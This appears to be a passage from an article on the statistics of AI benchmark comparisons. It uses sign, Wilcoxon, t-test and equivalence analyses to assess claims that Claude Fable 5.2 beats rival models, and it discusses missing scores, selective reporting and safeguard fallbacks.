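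Fable leads Carbon on six of the seven benchmarks for which Carbon has scores. For the sign test, the probability of six or more wins in seven fair coin tosses is (7 + 1)/128, so the two-tailed p-value is 0.125. For the Wilcoxon test, Fable's one loss has rank 2, so the rank sums are 26 and 2. Three of the 128 ways to divide the ranks 1 to 7 give a sum of 2 or less (no ranks, rank 1 alone and rank 2 alone), so the p-value is 2 × 3/128 = 0.047. The paired t-test on the average lead of 5.3 points gives a p-value of 0.023. Fable's lead is significant under the Wilcoxon test and the t-test but not under the sign test.

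Fable leads Astra on all ten benchmarks, which gives p = 2/1,024 = 0.002 in both the sign test and the Wilcoxon test. It also leads its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 on all 11 benchmarks that have a Fable score, which gives p = 0.001 for each comparison. Applying Holm's correction to the four Wilcoxon tests doesn't change which differences are significant, because the comparison with Carbon has the largest p-value and is still tested at the 0.05 threshold.

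The result against Carbon depends on the FrontierCode row, where Fable ran at a very high effort setting and Carbon ran at a medium one. Higher effort lets a model reason for longer. Without that row, six benchmarks remain and the Wilcoxon p-value rises to 0.094. More effort wouldn't necessarily have helped Carbon. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable scored lower on FrontierCode at its maximum setting than at the one in the table.

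Fable has scores on 11 benchmarks, but Carbon, which was still in limited release on the day of the announcement, has no score on four of them. If Fable won all four, it would have 10 wins out of 11 and a sign-test p-value of 0.012. If it lost all four, it would have six wins and a p-value of 1. Leaving out those four benchmarks is harmless only if the scores are missing for reasons unrelated to how well Carbon would have done.

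Missing scores also inflate counts of wins. Franzen counts 13 of 15 score lines where one of the new Claude models leads (AA-Briefcase has two lines). Three of those lines have scores only for Anthropic models. On a fourth, the cybersecurity benchmark CyScenarioBench, each company used its own tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic chose the benchmarks in its table, and its rivals choose others. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 100% on ExploitBench, three benchmarks that don't appear in Anthropic's table. If Astra beat Fable 5.2 on those three, Fable would have ten wins out of 13, and the sign test would give p = 0.09 instead of 0.002. Companies may also report different versions of the same benchmark. OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, while Anthropic's table gives it 79.5% on part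 of OSWorld 2.1.

When Fable's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model often answers instead, and Anthropic's scores for Fable include those answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this fallback kept independent testers of an earlier version from readily telling which model they were testing. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. The combined score is the relevant one for customers, because they get both models, but it doesn't measure Fable alone.

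The product page does not show how noisy each row is, since it gives no standard errors or numbers of questions. According to the software vendor Vellum, the table for Anthropic's previous release listed standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on Terminal-Bench-Science. If each model's standard error is 4 points and the correlation between models is 0.5, the difference between two models also has a standard error of 4 points. Fable's lead of 9.8 points over Carbon then has a p-value of 0.014, and its lead of 6.5 points over Astra has a p-value of 0.10. With no correlation, the p-values would be 0.08 and 0.25.

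Fable 5.2 is therefore very probably better than Fable 5.1, as Anthropic's announcement claims. The smallest of its 11 leads is 4.6 points, and the average is about 18. There is less evidence for each area, since coding has only two rows and reasoning and vision have about one each. The lead over GPT-6 Astra is also convincing for the kinds of work in the table. The lead over Carbon is probably real, but its statistical significance depends on one row.

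### Which analysis fits which claim

Four common claims about a new model need different analyses, and the same table supports them to different degrees:

| Claim | Analysis | Fable 5.2 against Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Better on this benchmark | Paired test on the questions, with clustered standard errors | Terminal-Bench-Science: p between about 0.01 and 0.08 |
| Better on most of these | One test per benchmark, then Dror and colleagues' count | Six leads out of seven, but probably too few clear ones |
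| Better in general | Wilcoxon, sign or t-test on one lead per benchmark | p = 0.023 to 0.125, on rows that Anthropic chose |
| No worse anywhere | A test on each benchmark that rules out a loss larger than a chosen margin | Not supported, because Carbon leads on AutomationBench |

The claim that a new model is better on a particular benchmark is the easiest to support, and the developer has all the necessary data. The result holds for further questions of the same kind under the same settings.

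**Better on most of these.** Some of Fable's leads may be luck, so counting them is not enough. If all seven differences between Fable and Carbon had the standard error of 4 points assumed above, and the benchmarks were independent, the one-sided p-values would run from 0.007 on Terminal-Bench-Science to 0.73 on AutomationBench. Using Dror and colleagues' Fisher-based method, we would then conclude that Fable is truly better on at least three of the seven. The p-value for at least four, a majority, would be 0.09. More questions on each benchmark would help here, because the claim concerns only these seven.

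OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". This is a claim that the model is better in general, including on tasks that no benchmark covers. The sample size for such a claim is the number of benchmarks, and the earlier cautions about related and selected benchmarks apply. Even if the p-value is small, the model that is better on average may do worse on some benchmarks. For example, Fable's average lead over Carbon has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 9.5 points. If the leads are normally distributed, the 95% interval for its lead on one more benchmark of the same sort runs from about −7 to +17 points, and Carbon would come out ahead about one time in six.

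Evaluators can also limit a general claim to the tasks they have evidence for. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR says it relied mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. A statistical test across tasks needs more than one task, so the conclusion depends on METR's judgement of how informative that task is. The 11 wins in Anthropic's table are consistent with METR's conclusion.

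**No worse anywhere.** A company that wants to replace an old model without breaking anything needs to show that the new one is no worse on any benchmark. The researcher sets a margin, such as one point, and runs one side of the equivalence test described earlier on each benchmark. The new model passes if the lower end of the 90% interval for its lead is above −1 point. Because every benchmark has to pass, the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, but they do need a lot of data. Suppose the two models are equally good, and on 10% of the questions one is right and the other wrong. A benchmark then needs about 6,200 questions to pass with 80% probability, and ten such benchmarks would all pass only 11% of the time. If the new model is two points better, each benchmark needs only about 700 questions for an 80% chance of passing.

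The claim also applies only to the benchmarks tested. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra on every benchmark with scores for both. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis still ranked Fable first on its overall index, but the new GPT-6.2 Astra led on Terminal-Bench-Science, on AA-Robotics and on AA-3D, where human graders rate interactive 3D scenes.
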